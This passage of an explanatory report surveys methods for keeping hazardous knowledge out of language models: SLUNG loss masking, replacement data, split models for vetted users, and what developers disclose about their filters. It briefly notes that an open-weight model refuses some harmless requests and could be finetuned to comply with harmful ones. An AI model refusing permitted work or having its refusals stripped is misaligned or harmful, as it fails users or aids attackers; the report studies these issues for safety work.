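loss = −Σ log p(low-risk token | preceding tokens) − Σ f(high-risk token | preceding tokens).

The model learns to predict low-risk tokens in the usual way, and the function f determines how it treats the high-risk ones. In the masked version, f is 0, so high-risk tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), which penalizes the model for giving a high-risk token a high probability p. The penalty is about 0.05 when p is 5% and 2.3 when p is 90%. In both versions, the model still receives the high-risk tokens as context, so it can use them to predict the low-risk tokens that follow.

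Wang and colleagues tested the method on toxic language. They took a nearly finished version of OLMo with 1 billion parameters and trained it on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They measured how toxic the model's writing was. They also trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal activity, as a test of how well the model recognized them.

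Models trained with SLUNG recognized toxic comments better than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and they wrote less toxic text. The model trained without the Reddit posts wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxic comments. Training on only the harmless sentences from the posts didn't improve recognition, so the toxic sentences seem to have been necessary. SLUNG's advantage remained after the researchers turned the models into assistants.

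A second experiment seems as if it should show whether SLUNG prevents a model from learning facts or only from stating them. Wang and colleagues finetuned models on answers to questions about invented authors, labeling the authors' names as high-risk and everything else as low-risk. They then asked the models the questions, which mentioned the authors by name.

| Training | Answers that include an author's name | Fully correct answers |
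|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The models trained with SLUNG learned many of the facts but avoided the names, for example by writing "she" instead. But the facts were in low-risk tokens, which the models trained on as usual. The experiment shows that a model can learn about something without learning to name it, but not what happens when the dangerous facts themselves are in the high-risk tokens.

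Whether the model learns a hazardous procedure therefore depends on which tokens the classifier labels. If it labels only the threats and insults in a dangerous manual, the model will train on the quantities and steps like any other text. If it labels "10 g" but not "two level teaspoons" in the next sentence, the model can still learn the amount.

The closest evidence on masking the facts themselves comes from Rathi and Radford's medical experiment. Masking removed much of the model's medical knowledge, so it seems to block learning as well as output. However, the knowledge was easier to restore after masking than after replacing the medical words with placeholders.

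Masking also failed to provide SLUNG's intended benefit. After refusal training, the model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, while the model that saw placeholders refused more. Seeing risky text may help a model recognize toxicity, which depends on how people use ordinary words, but it didn't help this model refuse questions about a technical subject.

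A model that understands hazardous text might also make better use of a dangerous document in its prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave for future work both pretraining from scratch and resistance to attacks on refusals. On the current evidence, SLUNG is a plausible alternative to rewriting for abusive text with no technical hazard, but a weaker choice than deletion for the hazardous core.

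### Replacement data and the cost to science

A filter that removes a lot of biology changes the balance of subjects in the corpus. To reduce this effect, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the annealing documents that their milder filter deleted with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had labeled harmless. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

Replacement may help explain why the milder filter did less damage to general knowledge than the strict one. But the milder filter also deleted about half as many annealing documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacement.

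Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, later made a stronger claim in a reply to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He said his team had found that the choice of replacement text mattered, and that adding more general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. His advice is useful because he ran the experiments, but a published comparison with and without replacement would be better evidence.

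Replacement text can also bring back some of the hazard. In the two-stage example, the second classifier clears about 990,000 documents, and 475 of them are hazardous documents it missed. Hazardous text is therefore nearly five times as common in this group as in the original corpus. If the developer included every cleared document a second time, the corpus would gain 475 more exposures. Ordinary textbooks that neither stage flagged would be a safer source, although they might not replace the specialist knowledge as well.

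Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of their filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters removed more medical ability but made the models worse at everything else. The researchers argue that larger models can tolerate strict filters because they learn the remaining subjects from fewer examples. They also warn that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the same fact is useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

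Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company had looked into filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data and decided against relying on it. Removing only information directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead favors classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

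Greenblatt had drawn attention to this account, and O'Brien replied that it left out too much to settle the question. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filter had been, whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He pointed out that his own team's filter had caused no notable loss on high-school and college biology.

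Both accounts could be accurate. O'Brien's team worked with a fairly weak model and tested factual knowledge, while Anthropic needs to limit much stronger models that can reason and search the web. A strong model may need only general biology to work out what the filter removed. But without details of Anthropic's tests, readers can't tell whether its filters failed for this reason or because they missed too many documents.

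Filtering may also seem redundant for a company that serves its own model, as long as its classifiers can stop the model from misusing documents it finds online. The same classifiers can then presumably stop it from misusing facts it remembers. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can switch such classifiers off. A developer might therefore reasonably accept a larger loss of scientific knowledge in an open-weight model than in one it serves itself.

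### Separate models for vetted users

O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid part of this trade-off. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered text and then make two versions of it. The general version would go straight to assistant training. The developer would first train the other version on the deleted documents and any other sensitive material, and would give access only to registered users such as biologists. O'Brien expected the general version, with scientific knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate, to be enough for more than 99% of users.

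Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal for companies that don't release their weights. They find that filtering has most of its effect early in pretraining, and conclude that a developer could restore the deleted knowledge without retraining from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The developer already has the deleted documents, while an attacker has to find them. But if deletion is as hard to reverse as O'Brien and colleagues found, the developer, too, may need a lot of specialist text and computation to produce a good model for scientists. No one seems to have built and compared the two versions at commercial scale.

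Two sets of weights would give stronger protection than Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Someone who stole the general version would not get the deleted knowledge. The specialist version would still be a target for theft, and its protection would depend on how well the developer checks its users. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested could serve the same purpose.

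The developer also has to decide who needs the specialist version. Virologists obviously do, but students, science journalists and doctors in small hospitals may need some of the same knowledge without belonging to an institution that can vouch for them. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlapped too much with the proxy knowledge, so the good result on that test doesn't show that the general version would serve such people well.

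### Recognizing danger after deletion

Deletion might also make it harder for a model to recognize a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford tested a harmless version of this problem by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of their filtered models. These distinguished medical from nonmedical words almost as well as classifiers trained on the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The filtered models did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, which supports the concern that deletion makes refusals less precise within the deleted subject.

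If a company serves the model itself, a separate classifier could make those distinctions. The developer could train it on the deleted documents, keep it private, and use it to screen conversations. The system could then recognize hazardous material without the main model being trained on it. This wouldn't protect an open-weight model.

Defensive work is a harder case because people who screen orders for synthetic DNA or investigate unusual outbreaks need help understanding threats. They would need the specialist version or a restricted database of documents that the model can consult. During an emergency, the developer might have to approve many new users quickly, which makes careful checks harder.

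### What developers disclose about their filters

Several large developers say they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but they have published few details. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements available in 2025 from companies including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None explained precisely what the company had filtered and how, how much it had removed, and how it had judged the result. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma filtered toxic or sexual content without publishing their exact criteria.

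Research papers give more detail. Chen and colleagues described Anthropic's experimental filters, but not the ones the company uses for its commercial models. Wei's account explains some of the company's reasoning in 2026 but gives no numbers.

In the 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection says it filtered out sexual content and personal data, and removed duplicate and near-duplicate text to reduce memorization. Its description of these safety filters doesn't mention one for biology, chemistry or computer attacks. It also took care to preserve valuable science, mathematics and code among the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

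Much of Beam's protection against harmful requests thus seems to come from later training. Reflection reports that, in its own tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. But Beam is open-weight, so someone could finetune it to comply with harmful requests, and these figures don't show how it would respond after that.

None of these disclosures gives outsiders enough information to estimate how many exposures survive. A developer would have to report its recall on planted documents and the share of each subject that it deleted. If it also rewrites hazardous documents, it would have to report how many versions it makes of each and how often they leak. A developer could report all this without publishing the dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, their models and the share of documents that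 each filter removed, but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution.
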